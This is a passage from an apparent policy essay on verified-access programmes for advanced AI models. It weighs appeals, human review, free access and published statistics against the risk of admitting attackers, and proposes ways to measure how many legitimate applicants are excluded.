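Honest people restored: 500 × 80% = 400

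Attackers let in: 9 × 10% = 0.9

The appeal helps 400 people but raises the average number of approved attackers from 1 to 1.9. That may be acceptable for a hosted model with good monitoring, but it probably isn't for downloadable weights unless the appeal reviewers are much harder to fool. These reviewers would also need to see secret evidence, so some might need security clearances. Anthropic lets users appeal bans, but its own safeguards team hears the appeals.

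Human review of unusual cases would help applicants who don't fit a form, but a persuasive liar may talk a reviewer into something that software would refuse. This is probably a good reason for OpenAI not to let ordinary support staff override decisions. It could instead send difficult cases to a small trained team. The team could accept different evidence but couldn't waive the need for it, and two people would have to approve each exception. In August, that team could have started with the users whose approval OpenAI had removed by mistake.

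Free hosted access removes the price barrier. OpenAI already offers GPT-Rosalind free for biodefence work, and its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure to apply for subsidies. People may resell free accounts, so a provider would still need to verify users and limit how much they can use. A subsidy also doesn't help somebody who can't pass the check.

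Statistics by country and type of applicant would let outsiders see patterns that no single applicant can. Attackers could also use the statistics to apply from wherever approval is most likely. Publishing them once a year, with small countries grouped together, would make them much less useful to attackers and protect applicants' privacy. This remedy perhaps faces the weakest security objection of all, because it doesn't change who gets access.

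### What would show whether exclusion is large

A provider could start by counting how many people began an application, how many couldn't finish, how many it refused, and how many got in after a retry or an appeal. The count of people who couldn't finish matters because it would include people like the one in nine who couldn't complete the financial check. The counts should separate individuals from organisations, and new firms from old ones.

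Different approval rates would not prove unfairness, since one group might send more incomplete applications or be impersonated more often. To test for bias, a provider could have its reviewers assess invented applications that differ only in the applicant's country or institution. The reviewers would have to believe the applications were real. If they approved 90% of those from well-known universities and 80% of those from unfamiliar ones, about 200 applications of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference.

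Neither method reaches people who never apply. To reach them, researchers could survey a random sample of people with an obvious use for the model, such as those credited with finding software flaws or scientists who have published on infectious disease. The survey would ask whether they wanted access, whether they applied, what put them off and what they used instead. The harm would be small if most of them had found an open model that met their needs, but large if many had given up the project, even at a provider that approved nearly everyone who applied.
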